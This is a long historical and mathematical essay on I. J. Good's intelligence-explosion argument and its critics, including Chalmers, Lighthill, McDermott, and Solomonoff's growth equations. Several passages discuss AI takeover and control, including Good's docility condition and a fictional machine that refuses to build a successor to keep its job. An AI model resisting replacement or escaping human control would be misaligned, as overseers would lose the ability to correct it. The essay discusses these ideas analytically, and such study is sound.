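This is a good answer to the objection that nothing can improve forever. Physical limits do not threaten the argument if they lie far above the human level, and Chalmers thought it unlikely that human brains were close to them. But it does not answer the case of halving gains, which have almost stopped after five rounds. Narrowing the thesis makes it easier to satisfy but provides no evidence that real machines would satisfy it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, started from the same paragraph of Good's in a later paper on the returns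 from reinvesting intelligence in itself, and called the question an open problem.

It is also somewhat unclear what "10% more intelligent" means. Chalmers pointed out that if the argument succeeds on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. In the top row of the table, intelligence rises by 10% a round, but its logarithm rises by a fixed amount, which is a shrinking percentage of the total. He therefore limited the argument to scales that agree well enough with people's intuitive idea of intelligence. He also restated the argument in terms of particular abilities, to answer doubts about whether intelligence is a single thing. Suppose that programming ability is self-amplifying, meaning that a better programmer can write a program that is a better programmer still, by at least as large a proportion. Programming ability will then explode,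 and so will any other ability that keeps rising with it.

Machines can get better at building machines without getting better at everything else, such as medicine, at the same pace. One of the editors of *The Scientist Speculates* had already raised this issue in a note at the end of Good's essay. He wrote that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them, and gave psychical research as an example. The general point stands, though the example is a poor one, since psychical research may have failed because there was nothing to discover.

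Chalmers made all of his conclusions conditional on nothing preventing intelligent systems from using their abilities. He called possible obstacles "defeaters" and gave disasters, a lack of inclination and deliberate prevention as examples. Good had already considered a lack of inclination. He knew a science-fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. His solution was to let such a machine improve itself instead, by acquiring new equipment, until it had changed "out of all recognition".

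Equipment costs money, however, and Chalmers allowed in a footnote that a shortage of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the ability was never there. If it counts as a defeater, objections about the cost of hardware do not refute the argument, but only because its conclusion no longer applies to a world in which hardware is scarce.

Good does not say in either text how long a round of improvement would take. Chalmers separated this question from the size of the gains by distinguishing an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", and noted that either could happen without the other. In his example, a machine needs two years of its own working time to produce a successor that is 10% more intelligent and twice as fast. The first round takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and infinitely many rounds fit into four years. If the successors are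 no faster, each 10% gain takes two years, so intelligence grows exponentially at about 5% a year and takes 98 years to reach 100 times the first machine's level. Both versions satisfy the proportionality thesis, but probably only the first would seem like an explosion to people living through it.

### What the machine would be worth

Good analysed the cost of the first machine in more detail than the behaviour of later ones. In 1965 he estimated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost about $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron. This implies ten billion neurons, the number he had given for the human cortex in 1962, although elsewhere in the 1965 paper he put the cortex at about five billion.

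To judge whether such a machine was worth the money, Good borrowed an estimate from C. F. Carter, who had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world. Good made this a unit of value. An ultraintelligent machine would by definition be worth far more than one Keynes, and since it would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, he thought a "megakeynes", or a million Keyneses, might not be extravagant. He doubted that anyone would spend more than a "millikeynes", a thousandth of one. At the exchange rate of the time, $2.80 to the pound, these units convert to the following sums.

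| | In keynes | In pounds | In dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an ultraintelligent machine | 1,000,000 | 10^17 | 2.8 × 10^17 |
| Value of Keynes | 1 | 100 billion | 280 billion |
| Brain at ten dollars a neuron | 0.36 | 36 billion | 100 billion |
| Likely funding, at most | 0.001 | 100 million | 280 million |

The funding falls short of the cost by a factor of about 360. At ten dollars per neuron, a millikeynes buys 28 million neurons, and the price would have to fall below three cents for it to buy ten billion. Good joked that it might be difficult to raise even a millikeynes without first building the machine. He hoped that by 1980 or so, people working very closely with ordinary computers would achieve enough to attract large grants.

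Still, he thought even a small chance of success would justify the spending. The spending breaks even when the chance of success times the machine's value equals the cost. With a cost of 0.001 keynes and a value of 1,000,000 keynes, the break-even chance is 10^−9, or one in a billion. The online transcription of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* has "108" here, with the transcriber's reminder to check the superscript. A chance can't be greater than 1, so the exponent must have lost a minus sign, and Good probably wrote 10^−8. At that chance, one in 100 million, the expected value would be ten times the cost.

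The result depends almost entirely on the megakeynes, which in dollars of the time was more than 100,000 years of world economic output. A guess that large can justify nearly any expense. Good also admitted that "the sign is uncertain", since the machine might make the human race redundant. Suppose a finished machine has a chance q of doing a megakeynes of harm, and otherwise does a megakeynes of good. Its expected value is then 1 − 2q megakeynes. If q is 0.4, the break-even chance of success rises only from one in a billion to five in a billion. But if q is above a half, the project cannot break even, and a higher chance of success lowers its expected value. Whether q is above or below a half therefore matters far more than the price of a neuron, and Good did not estimate q.

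In the 1962 essay, Good also gave a cost estimate as a power of ten with a margin of error, but the exponent is garbled beyond recovery in the digitised text that circulates online. He called the figure high but "cheap at the price", and justified it by the cortex's ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred branches, or dendrites. He also thought it might be an overestimate, because electronic parts would soon be about a million times as fast as neurons. If one part could do the work of a million neurons by handling them in turn, 10,000 parts would be enough for a brain. By 1965 he was less hopeful, because recalling a memory seemed to require searching many places at once. He thought the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", with millions of units working simultaneously.

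### Forecasts and second thoughts

In 1962 Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. He added that he might be wrong and that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that it did not. In the 1965 paper he was more cautious and thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected one within a few decades.

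No ultraintelligent machine was built by the end of the twentieth century, but Good was more accurate about what such machines would be like. He expected the first one to contain a vast artificial neural network that would learn the meanings of words by reinforcement, much as a child does, without anyone first having to solve all the problems of semantics. In 1962 he had predicted that people would be able to program computers in ordinary typed language if and only if nearly perfect machine translation became possible, because both required a grasp of meaning. Large neural networks trained on text made both possible in the 2020s.

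In his most famous sentence, Good wrote that people will need no further inventions after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, and the one in Chalmers's paper stops just before it. The condition applies only to people's need for further inventions, and the explosion would follow just as well from a disobedient machine. The condition is also somewhat circular, because people would rely on the machine's docility to learn how to keep it docile. Good's remedy for a machine that refuses to design a successor makes this problem worse, because it gives new equipment to a machine that has just refused an instruction.

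In 1962 Good wanted there eventually to be only one ultraintelligent machine, controlled by the United Nations, so that rival machines could not come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed that the two machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge. By 1970 he was suggesting that people start an association to deal with the dangers.

Good seems to have become much gloomier in old age. His 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man" depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award, he wrote an autobiographical note in the third person, saying he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note out at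 the ceremony. The film-maker James Barrat got it years later from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, and described it in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from a book on the dangers of AI.

Barrat called this a U-turn, which slightly overstates the change. Good had already named human extermination as a possible outcome in his 1959 lecture, and in 1965 he was unsure whether the machine's value was positive or negative. He later changed his mind about which outcome was likelier. In the passage Barrat quotes, Good did not withdraw the argument for an intelligence explosion, and he still expected the machines to end up in charge.

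## Objections of the 1960s and 1970s: cost, size and search

Good's argument met little criticism at first, because few people discussed it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* he found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction. Most critics of the time instead disputed that people could or should build a machine with human intelligence at all. Good himself raised some of the most direct objections to the explosion in his 1962 essay and its notes.

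### Human brains by the usual method

Bowden objected on British television in August 1962 that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. A speaker at an engineering meeting made a similar point. Good believed this showed that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion.

Bowden's cost objection holds for a single machine that thinks as well and as fast as one person. Good put the cost of simulating a brain at $100 billion. If raising and educating a child cost $50,000 at the time (an invented figure), the same money would have raised and educated two million people. But Good expected electronic parts to be about a million times as fast as neurons, so a simulated brain that used all of that speed would do the work of a million people, at $100,000 per person.

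Good relied on his premise about doubling the cost rather than on this reply. If the second $100 billion buys only the equivalent of a second person, Bowden's objection still holds, because parents can produce two people as easily as one. His objection fails if the money buys a mind that can do what no number of ordinary people can do together, because parents can't produce such a mind. Good's answer therefore requires both that further gains be cheap and that extra people can't substitute for them, but he discussed only the cost.

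In 1962 Good wrote that if machine intelligence turned out to have a ceiling, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in "specially bred men and women", who might then find a way past it. Such people could in principle breed still abler successors, but each round would take a human generation. At a gain of 10% every 25 years, a hundredfold improvement would take about 1,200 years.

Teaching also improves human minds, so it is a useful test of Good's reasoning. In a later reply to his critics, Chalmers recalled that a teacher in a Berkeley audience had suggested a parody of the argument. If a superteacher is someone who surpasses every existing teacher, and teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. People have taught teachers for thousands of years without such an explosion. Chalmers answered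 that a teacher who is 10% better does not necessarily produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain's capacity may impose diminishing returns. Machines do differ from brains in that their designers can add capacity. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so the form alone can't establish an explosion.

### Large brains, small experiments and ceilings

Good wondered in a note whether a brain, like a business or a country, could be too large. Beyond a certain number of neurons, it might face "insuperable problems of organisation" and be mentally unbalanced. This would explain why genius seems allied to madness and why people are not much more intelligent than they are.

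The worry has some basis in arithmetic, because if every part of a system has to deal directly with every other, doubling the number of parts roughly quadruples the number of links. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. Ten billion neurons form 5 × 10^19 pairs, but the brain evidently leaves most of these unlinked, since at Good's figure of a hundred dendrites per neuron it has only one dendrite for every 50 million pairs. A larger brain might need to be organised differently, but it would not need to link every neuron to every other.

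Good preferred other explanations for the limits of human intelligence. Neurons may be as small as they can be without making their signals too noisy. A larger head would make people top-heavy, and a taller body would strain the bones. Those limits on head size and height don't apply to a machine housed in a building. He also expected machines to communicate so much faster than human committees, which have to rely on speech, that several machines could act as one. In 1965 he added that whales, by one estimate, have about three times as many neurons as people. "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!" he wrote. If the estimate was right, whales are evidence that a brain can be much larger than a human one and still work, but also that extra neurons alone are not enough for scientific ability.

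R. A. Fairthorne raised a different problem of size in a private message to Good. He warned that experiments on artificial neural networks with too few components might be very misleading, and compared this to the "scale effect" in mechanical engineering. A model bridge built at a tenth of full size has a thousandth of the weight, but its supports have a hundredth of the cross-section. The supports of the full-sized bridge therefore carry ten times as much weight per square centimetre, so a design that passes every test as a model may collapse at full size.

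Fairthorne's warning about scale was a serious difficulty for Good, who expected people to build small machines before anyone designed an ultraintelligent one. But scale can also help, because large networks may learn tasks that small ones cannot, as happened with language. Almost nothing about the networks of the 1960s suggested that much larger ones would learn to translate and converse. Fairthorne's warning is still a good reason to distrust any growth law fitted to small systems, whether the law predicts an explosion or a halt.

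Good doubted that machine intelligence had a ceiling, but he described what machines would do if it had one. They would be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information. They would translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, but most of the results would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

A ceiling on machine intelligence below the human level would prevent Good's first machine, but a ceiling just above that level would still let machines become faster and more numerous. Chalmers imagined a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses achieved in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Five years contain about 158 million seconds, so minds like theirs could match this being by working about 158 million times faster.

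The editor who added a comment to Good's essay also suggested that people might keep an advantage in some of the hardest fields of science, because they could get clues from experiences "not translatable into machine language". Machines have since learned from photographs, recordings and ordinary prose, so the range of such experiences is narrower than it looked in 1962.

### The combinatorial explosion

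The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973), a British paper symposium, contains the best-known statement of the objection from search. The Science Research Council, which funded British university science, had asked the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill for an outsider's view of artificial intelligence. He spent two months on the task and listed Good among the fifty or so people whose writings, letters or conversation he drew on, but he did not discuss the intelligence explosion. He wrote about the field's disappointing record and singled out one general cause, a failure to appreciate the "combinatorial explosion".

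Lighthill's objection concerned how rapidly the number of possible combinations grows as the number of things increases. Twenty facts form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million possible groups of all sizes. Forty facts form about a trillion groups. A machine that must search the groups for a useful one can therefore become slower as it learns more.

The same growth appears when a machine plans ahead. If each step offers b choices, looking d steps ahead means examining b^d positions. A machine that can examine N positions in the time available can therefore look d = log N/log b steps ahead. Doubling the hardware doubles N and adds log 2/log b steps, whatever the size of N. That is 0.30 of a step with 10 choices and 0.19 with 35, roughly the number of legal moves in an ordinary chess position.

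| Positions examined | Steps ahead, 10 choices | Steps ahead, 35 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 3.9 |
| 2 million | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 billion | 9 | 5.8 |
| 1 trillion | 12 | 7.8 |
| 1,000 trillion | 15 | 9.7 |

If computing power doubles every two years, a machine can search one step deeper every 6.6 years when each step offers 10 choices, and every 10.3 years when each offers 35. Search depth therefore grows only linearly while computing power grows exponentially. Lighthill reported that specialists in automatic theorem proving had learned this from experience, as the combinatorial explosion kept "rapidly cancelling out any advantages from increase in computer power".

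The straight-line growth in depth assumes that hardware keeps growing at the same rate, but Good's machines would help to design the hardware. If the growth rate of N rises in proportion to the depth of search, N follows the x ln x law of the first section and grows as a double exponential, while depth grows exponentially. With 10 choices and a starting depth of six steps, depth doubles in 28 years instead of 40, and doubles again in another 28 years instead of 80. The feedback remains, but it is much weaker because the computation needed for search grows exponentially with depth.

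### Shortcuts

The formula b^d gives the amount of work needed to examine every possibility, which people rarely do. They use heuristics, rules of thumb that usually reduce the searching but can fail. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who contributed to the symposium, gave the example of travelling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going to London first.

A better search method can save as much time as decades of hardware improvements. In *Time Is*, a talk from September 1964, Campaigne described a problem with six unknowns, each with forty possible values. A blind search has about four billion combinations to try. If a sub-goal settles three of the unknowns first, two searches of 64,000 combinations are enough, or 128,000 in all. This reduces the search by a factor of 32,000, equivalent to about 15 doublings of hardware speed.

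In chess, a program can stop examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than another already considered. This method, alpha-beta pruning, never changes the program's choice of move, and at best it roughly doubles the depth of search. To get the same gain from hardware alone, a machine that examines a million positions would have to examine a million times as many, as the table shows.

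Lighthill knew that heuristics worked, but he was pessimistic because people had supplied them. The best chess programs of 1972 played like experienced amateurs, using a formula that people had devised for judging positions. He argued that the intelligence was human and that the computer contributed speed and reliability. This is a stronger objection to Good than the size of the search, b^d. If every shortcut has to come from a person, a more capable machine does not find better shortcuts, and Good's feedback loop fails.

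The psychologist Stuart Sutherland, replying in the same volume, thought it did not matter who had supplied the heuristics, because learning how to use them was worthwhile in itself. He conceded that nobody yet knew how to make a program create its own heuristics. Doubting that heuristics could ever cope with large bodies of knowledge seemed to him "almost an act of faith". The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, added that researchers had recognised the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. He admitted that some researchers had briefly expected too much from general-purpose heuristics.

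McCarthy had also bet £250 that chess programs would do better by 1978, and he lost. The first machine to beat the world champion in a match did so in 1997, and it still relied heavily on human chess knowledge. In 2017 AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned which moves deserved attention by playing against itself. Within a day it was stronger than the leading chess program, which judged positions using a formula that people had written. So machines can discover their own shortcuts, at least where they can play millions of games and the rules determine the winner.

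Language is a harder test of Lighthill's view. He admired a program by Terry Winograd that could converse about coloured blocks on an imaginary table, but he expected the combinatorial explosion to "violently" oppose extending it to a much wider range of subjects. Neural networks later learned to converse about nearly anything without searching every possible grouping of what they had learned.

Search still takes a lot of computation even with these shortcuts. Reducing the number of choices considered at each step from 35 to 5 means that each doubling of computing power adds 0.43 of a step of depth instead of 0.19, but every doubling still adds the same amount if nothing else changes. For faster progress, the shortcuts have to keep improving. The objection therefore depends on whether machines can keep finding better ones, which is close to asking whether Chalmers's proportionality thesis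 is true.

Human intelligence also had to develop despite the combinatorial explosion. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, when the number of operations grows exponentially with the size of a task, all but the smallest cases exceed the resources of any plausible brain. Yet people design computers, so designing them can't require searching through every possible design.

### McDermott and P versus NP

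The Yale computer scientist Drew McDermott gave the search objection a more mathematical form in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. He based it on whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science.

Some problems have fast general methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives the example of deciding whether two whole numbers have a common factor. Euclid's method needs at most about 500 divisions for a pair of hundred-digit numbers. The article also discusses the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true by some choice of true and false values for its variables. Checking one choice is quick, but a formula with 100 variables allows about 10^30 choices, and every known method takes exponentially long in the worst cases.

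P is the class of problems that some method can always solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in polynomial time. The formula problem is "NP-complete", which means that a polynomial-time method for it would provide one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists and that P ≠ NP, but the question was still open in early December 2026.

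McDermott argued that if P ≠ NP, then Chalmers's extendible methods, meaning methods that people can easily improve, do not exist. In McDermott's formal version, each round of improvement must produce a program that solves, in polynomial time, every solvable problem up to a certain size in an NP-complete class, and that size increases with each round. If quick rounds could keep producing such programs, running enough rounds would solve NP-complete problems of any size in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

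Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who worked on the risks of AI, agreed that P probably does not equal NP but denied that this made an intelligence explosion less plausible. Muehlhauser posted their reply in *Anyone have any questions for David Chalmers?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. They wrote that an explosion only requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms people, and that people can't solve every NP-complete problem quickly either. Muehlhauser added that he had sent the reply to McDermott, who agreed with it.

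The reply is convincing. A company planning delivery routes wants good routes rather than a guarantee of the best possible route in every case, and an engineer designing a computer is in much the same position. An intelligence explosion does not require every ability to grow explosively, though some abilities will resist improvement if P ≠ NP. For example, a machine that solves the formula problem by trying every choice can handle only about 20 more variables if it becomes a million times faster.

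McDermott also doubted that any known method could be extended far enough, and the argument about P and NP does not settle that. Chalmers answered that his argument required only a method that could be extended a little, from human-level machines to somewhat better ones, which could then invent their own methods. He was disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper had focused on the proportionality thesis, which he thought the argument largely depended on.

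Another commentator, Selmer Bringsjord, argued from computability theory that ordinary computers can never create a machine that computes what no ordinary computer can, and so can never reach the highest level in Chalmers's argument. Chalmers replied that mice, ordinary people and Einstein may all belong to the same computational class, so a machine in that class could still be far more intelligent than Einstein. Bringsjord's objection has the same weakness as McDermott's, because both men required much more of the machines than Good did.

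### Minsky, the NSA and other early readers

Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, endorsed the idea in 1966 in a passage that Scientific American has reprinted. He wrote that a program with a model of its own workings could use its problem-solving ability to improve itself. Once people had devised programs with "a genuine capacity for self-improvement", a "rapid evolutionary process" would begin. He added that existing programs weren't quite smart enough, because they could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. This threshold is useful and similar to von Neumann's critical size, but Minsky gave no growth rate in the passage and did not explain why the process should be rapid.

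At least one essay, *Human Enhancement Beyond the Machine Age*, accepted Minsky's statement and quoted it as a reason for designers of homes, cities and communications to feel some urgency.

Howard Campaigne of the US National Security Agency (NSA), whose example of six unknowns appears above, endorsed Good's argument early, in a 1964 talk. He wrote that if learning has no limit, and he saw no reason why it should, then a learning machine is the last invention people will ever have to make. The talk's bibliography, which the bookseller J. F. Ptak has reprinted, includes a draft by Good from May 1963, so the argument was circulating at least two years before its publication.

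Campaigne did not expect faster computers to be enough. He assumed that chess had 10^120 positions and that only a millionth of them mattered. A machine that examined a million a second would still need 3 × 10^100 years, so speed "will not do much; it will take software". He also called it "fatuous" to say that the chess champion would soon be a machine, arguing that cyclists are not allowed to enter Olympic footraces.

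Campaigne was not speaking for the NSA, where opinion varied. In the 1970s a reviewer in Cryptolog, an in-house NSA magazine, found the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's case against artificial intelligence strong and well reasoned. Dreyfus questioned what digital computers could do at all, so his objections applied to Good's first ultraintelligent machine and not specifically to the explosion.

Public discussion in the 1960s tended to concern the simpler fear that machines would outthink people. In the *Fortune* article *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, Burck (1964) described the worry that computers would leave most people in a humiliatingly inferior role. In this passage, he attributes the expected improvement in computers to artificial intelligence research and does not suggest that the computers would do the research. Good reached a much larger audience indirectly, when Stanley Kubrick consulted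 him for the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). One of the film's main characters is the paranoid supercomputer HAL 9000 (History of Information).

### The missed dates

Good's guess of 1978 was wrong, and so was his later view that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive within the twentieth century. Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as forecasting "three to eight years", and that forecast had also failed by 1978. Some scientists who wrote to Lighthill in 1972 predicted machines more intelligent than people by 2000. Lighthill sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect, in the twentieth century, general systems that could learn and organise a large body of knowledge. He was right about that, and he refused to base anything on speculation about the twenty-first century.

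The missed dates show that Good badly underestimated how long the first machine would take to build. This counts against his judgment of how hard the task was, but less against his view of which part would be hardest. Lighthill found that programs already played respectable chess, while researchers were struggling to give robots the coordination of eye and hand that an octopus can learn. That fits Good's suspicion that matching a small lizard would be a bigger problem than playing draughts.

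I. J. Good's central claim was that if people build an ultraintelligent machine, an intelligence explosion will follow. Nobody had built one by 1978 or by 2000, so the claim was still untested at both dates. An ultraintelligent machine that failed to improve on its own design, or improved on it only slightly, would have been evidence against it.

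## The first equations: population in 1960, computer research in 1985

The first equation for a process like Good's intelligence explosion described human population growth. In November 1960, two years after Good's lecture at IBM, three members of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois fitted world population to a hyperbola that becomes infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The American scientist Ray Solomonoff published similar equations for artificial intelligence in 1985. In both cases, a community improves its technology, and the better technology enlarges the community.

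### The doomsday formula

Biologists usually assumed that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded, which leads to the logistic curve. In *Doomsday* (1960), von Foerster, Mora and Amiot argued that this assumption suits creatures that compete because they can't communicate. People can communicate and form coalitions, until humanity is in effect playing a single game against nature. A larger coalition may play it better, and the growth rate would then rise with the population.

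They wrote the yearly growth rate as a·N^(1/k), where N is the population and a and k are constants fitted to the data. This makes dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k), a power law with an exponent above 1 for any positive k. An equation of this form always reaches a singularity, so fitting it to the data determined only the date.

The three authors found 24 independent estimates of world population between the time of Christ and the 1950s. The best fit was

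N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99,

where t is the year. The growth exponent is 2.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to the population. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. The margin of error on the date was 5.5 years either way, and the choice of a particular Friday was a joke. 13 November was von Foerster's birthday, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*.

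One year before the population becomes infinite, the formula gives 179 billion people. About eleven hours before, it gives one person for every square metre of land. Von Foerster and colleagues wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but be "squeezed to death".

They also ran the formula backwards. It gives 200,000 people a million years ago, which is not absurd, but it puts the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed. The trend looked very stable because, by their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the population figures of his own time to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

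### Kremer's explanation

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer replaced the vague idea of a coalition against nature with a definite mechanism. In his model, more people produce more inventions, and the inventions allow the land to support more people.

Let B be the level of technology and N the population. Land is fixed, so each additional worker adds less than the one before, and total output is B·N^α with α below 1. Output per person is B/N^(1 − α). Kremer assumed, following Malthus, that population grows until output per person falls to a fixed subsistence level. N is then proportional to B^(1/(1 − α)). If α is two thirds, roughly Kremer's figure, N is proportional to B³, so doubling the level of technology supports eight times as many people.

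The second assumption is that each person is equally likely to invent something, whatever the size of the population. An invention takes the same effort to develop whether a thousand people use it or a billion do, so a larger population improves everyone's technology faster. Kremer set the growth rate of B equal to g·N, where g is the research productivity of one person. Since N grows three times as fast as B in percentage terms, its growth rate is 3g·N, so dN/dt = 3g·N². This is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2, close to the 2.01 in the 1960 equation.

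Kremer tested the prediction on population estimates from a million years ago to 1990. The yearly growth rate rose by about half a percentage point for each additional billion people, and it was close to zero when the population was close to zero, as the model requires. When he estimated the exponent from the data, he got values equivalent to a p between 1.9 and 2.4, all well above 1. The values varied with how he weighted the periods and whether he included the most recent ones.

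A good fit does not show that population caused the inventions. Kremer's best evidence for the cause comes from the end of the last ice age, when rising seas cut several regions off from one another. If more people mean more inventions, the larger regions should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania, which is also their order by land area. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put at 1 in 24 the probability that the four inhabited regions would fall into this order by chance. This is suggestive, but the regions also differed in climate, crops and animals, and four cases are too few to separate the effects of these differences from the effect of population.

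The hyperbola may also cover a shorter period than the 1960 paper claimed. In *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Victor Yakovenko refitted the history with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He found that population grew exponentially at first, then gradually faster than exponentially, and became hyperbolic only around 1700, with a singularity in 2030. By Kremer's figures, population grew only about fivefold between 1700 and 1960, from 610 million to 3 billion. Kremer did find that the growth rate had risen long before 1700, from 0.037% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073% between the year 1 and 1600, but the growth rate also rises on many curves that aren't hyperbolas.

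### Why population left the curve

Different writers date the end of hyperbolic growth to 1960, 1970 or 1993. They can all be right, because the growth rate departed from the hyperbolic curve long before the population did. The table compares the growth that the 1960 formula requires with the growth that Kremer recorded.

| Decade | Yearly growth on the curve | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
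| 1950s | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| 1960s | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970s | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980s | 2.4% | 1.8% |

The population's growth rate peaked in the 1960s and fell below the formula's in the 1970s, but by then the population was already larger than the formula predicted. In 1990 it was 5.3 billion, while the formula gave 5.0 billion. The mathematician Brad Willms pointed out in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still ahead at the halfway point in 1994. Someone who checked only the total would have thought the formula was doing well a quarter of a century after the growth rate began to fall. The formula then passed 8 billion in 2003 and rose far above the real population, which was a little over 8 billion on 13 November 2026.

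More people still made more inventions, and the inventions still made people richer, but the feedback broke because richer people stopped having more children. In Kremer's fuller model, population takes time to grow, so income rises above subsistence once technology improves fast enough. Extra income leads to more surviving children when incomes are low but fewer when they are high, partly because schooling costs more and partly because a parent's time, especially a mother's, is worth more in wages. Kremer noted that without this fall in fertility, his own equation would also produce an infinite population.

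Biology would have stopped the population from following the hyperbola in any case. At the beginning of 2024 the curve required growth of 34% a year. Women of childbearing age make up about a quarter of the population, so growth would have fallen short even if each of them had a baby every year. Sandberg's survey of growth models reports that in a revised model, which limits how fast people can reproduce, the singularity disappears and growth reaches its inflection point in about 2000.

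Von Foerster and colleagues did not really expect an infinite population, and they proposed a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the population steady by cutting the birth rate to about half. They thought it would be extraordinarily difficult to set up, and mentioned heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The computer scientist Luis Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes this discussion as proof that the date was tongue-in-cheek. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960. Cohen's explanation was that people chose to have fewer children, which the formula did not allow for.

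A growth model that has fitted the data closely for a long time can still fail when behaviour changes. All 24 estimates came from centuries in which people had more children when they had more food, so none of them could show what would happen when people stopped doing so. The failure shows that hyperbolic growth requires every link in the loop to keep working, and that a link can fail while resources are still plentiful. It does not show that such growth is impossible, since something like it seems to have gone on for at least two and a half centuries.

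*1960*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2019), blames the same broken link for the fact that economic growth also stopped accelerating in about 1960. Alexander credited this argument largely to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. People had begun turning wealth into machines such as tractors, which do the work of many people but can't invent anything. Artificial intelligence could restore the link, because money would buy AI systems that do research. Alexander added that this could restart hyperbolic growth even if the systems were not much more intelligent than people.

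### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff had written down equations for that process 34 years earlier. He had attended the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave artificial intelligence its name, and he is best known for a general theory of prediction that gives more weight to explanations that can be written as shorter programs. His growth model takes up about a page of *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985). *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026), a biography by his wife, describes the model's "Infinity Point" as an early version of Kurzweil's singularity.

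The model has two growing quantities. The first, C, is the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines that can do the same work. It starts at 1, the size of the human community, which stays constant. The second, x, is the computing power that a dollar buys, and it also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on AI, measured so that R = 1 would buy machines equal to the whole human community in one year at the starting price.

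The first equation is

dC/dt = R·x,

which means that the community grows by as many machines as the year's budget buys. In the second equation, computing power per dollar improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of researchers:

dx/dt = A·C·x.

Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone doubled x every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or 0.173. A community twice as large doubles x in two years.

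To combine the equations, divide the second by the first. The x cancels and leaves dx/dC = A·C/R, so x depends only on C. Adding up from the starting point, where both are 1, gives x = 1 + A(C² − 1)/(2R). Putting this into the first equation gives

dC/dt = A(C² − 1)/2 + R.

When C is large, the C² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. The right-hand side is positive from the start for any positive R, so C always becomes infinite at a finite date. The integral in the first section gives this date by adding up the time each small step in C takes.

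| R | Years to infinity, by direct integration | Years printed in 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 4.62 |
| 0.1 | 11.0 | 11.11 |
| 0.01 | 21.4 | 21.51 |
| 0.001 | 33.9 | not given |

Solomonoff's printed figures are all about a tenth of a year too long, and Sandberg repeats them. Solomonoff may have calculated them by solving the equation in short steps, a method that lags behind a curve that bends upwards. The error doesn't affect his argument.

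Cutting spending a hundredfold, from 1 to 0.01, multiplies the time until the infinity by less than five, because human researchers keep improving computers regardless of the AI budget. With a tenth of the money, a buyer can wait until computing is ten times cheaper and then buy the same machines. At one doubling every four years, that wait is 13.3 years, so any tenfold cut in spending adds at most 13.3 years.

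Solomonoff thought that R = 0.1 was realistic. He guessed that hardware with the power of a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand such machines, which he took as equal to the computer science community, would have cost $100 billion. If the price halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million after forty years. A budget of $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community in the first year.

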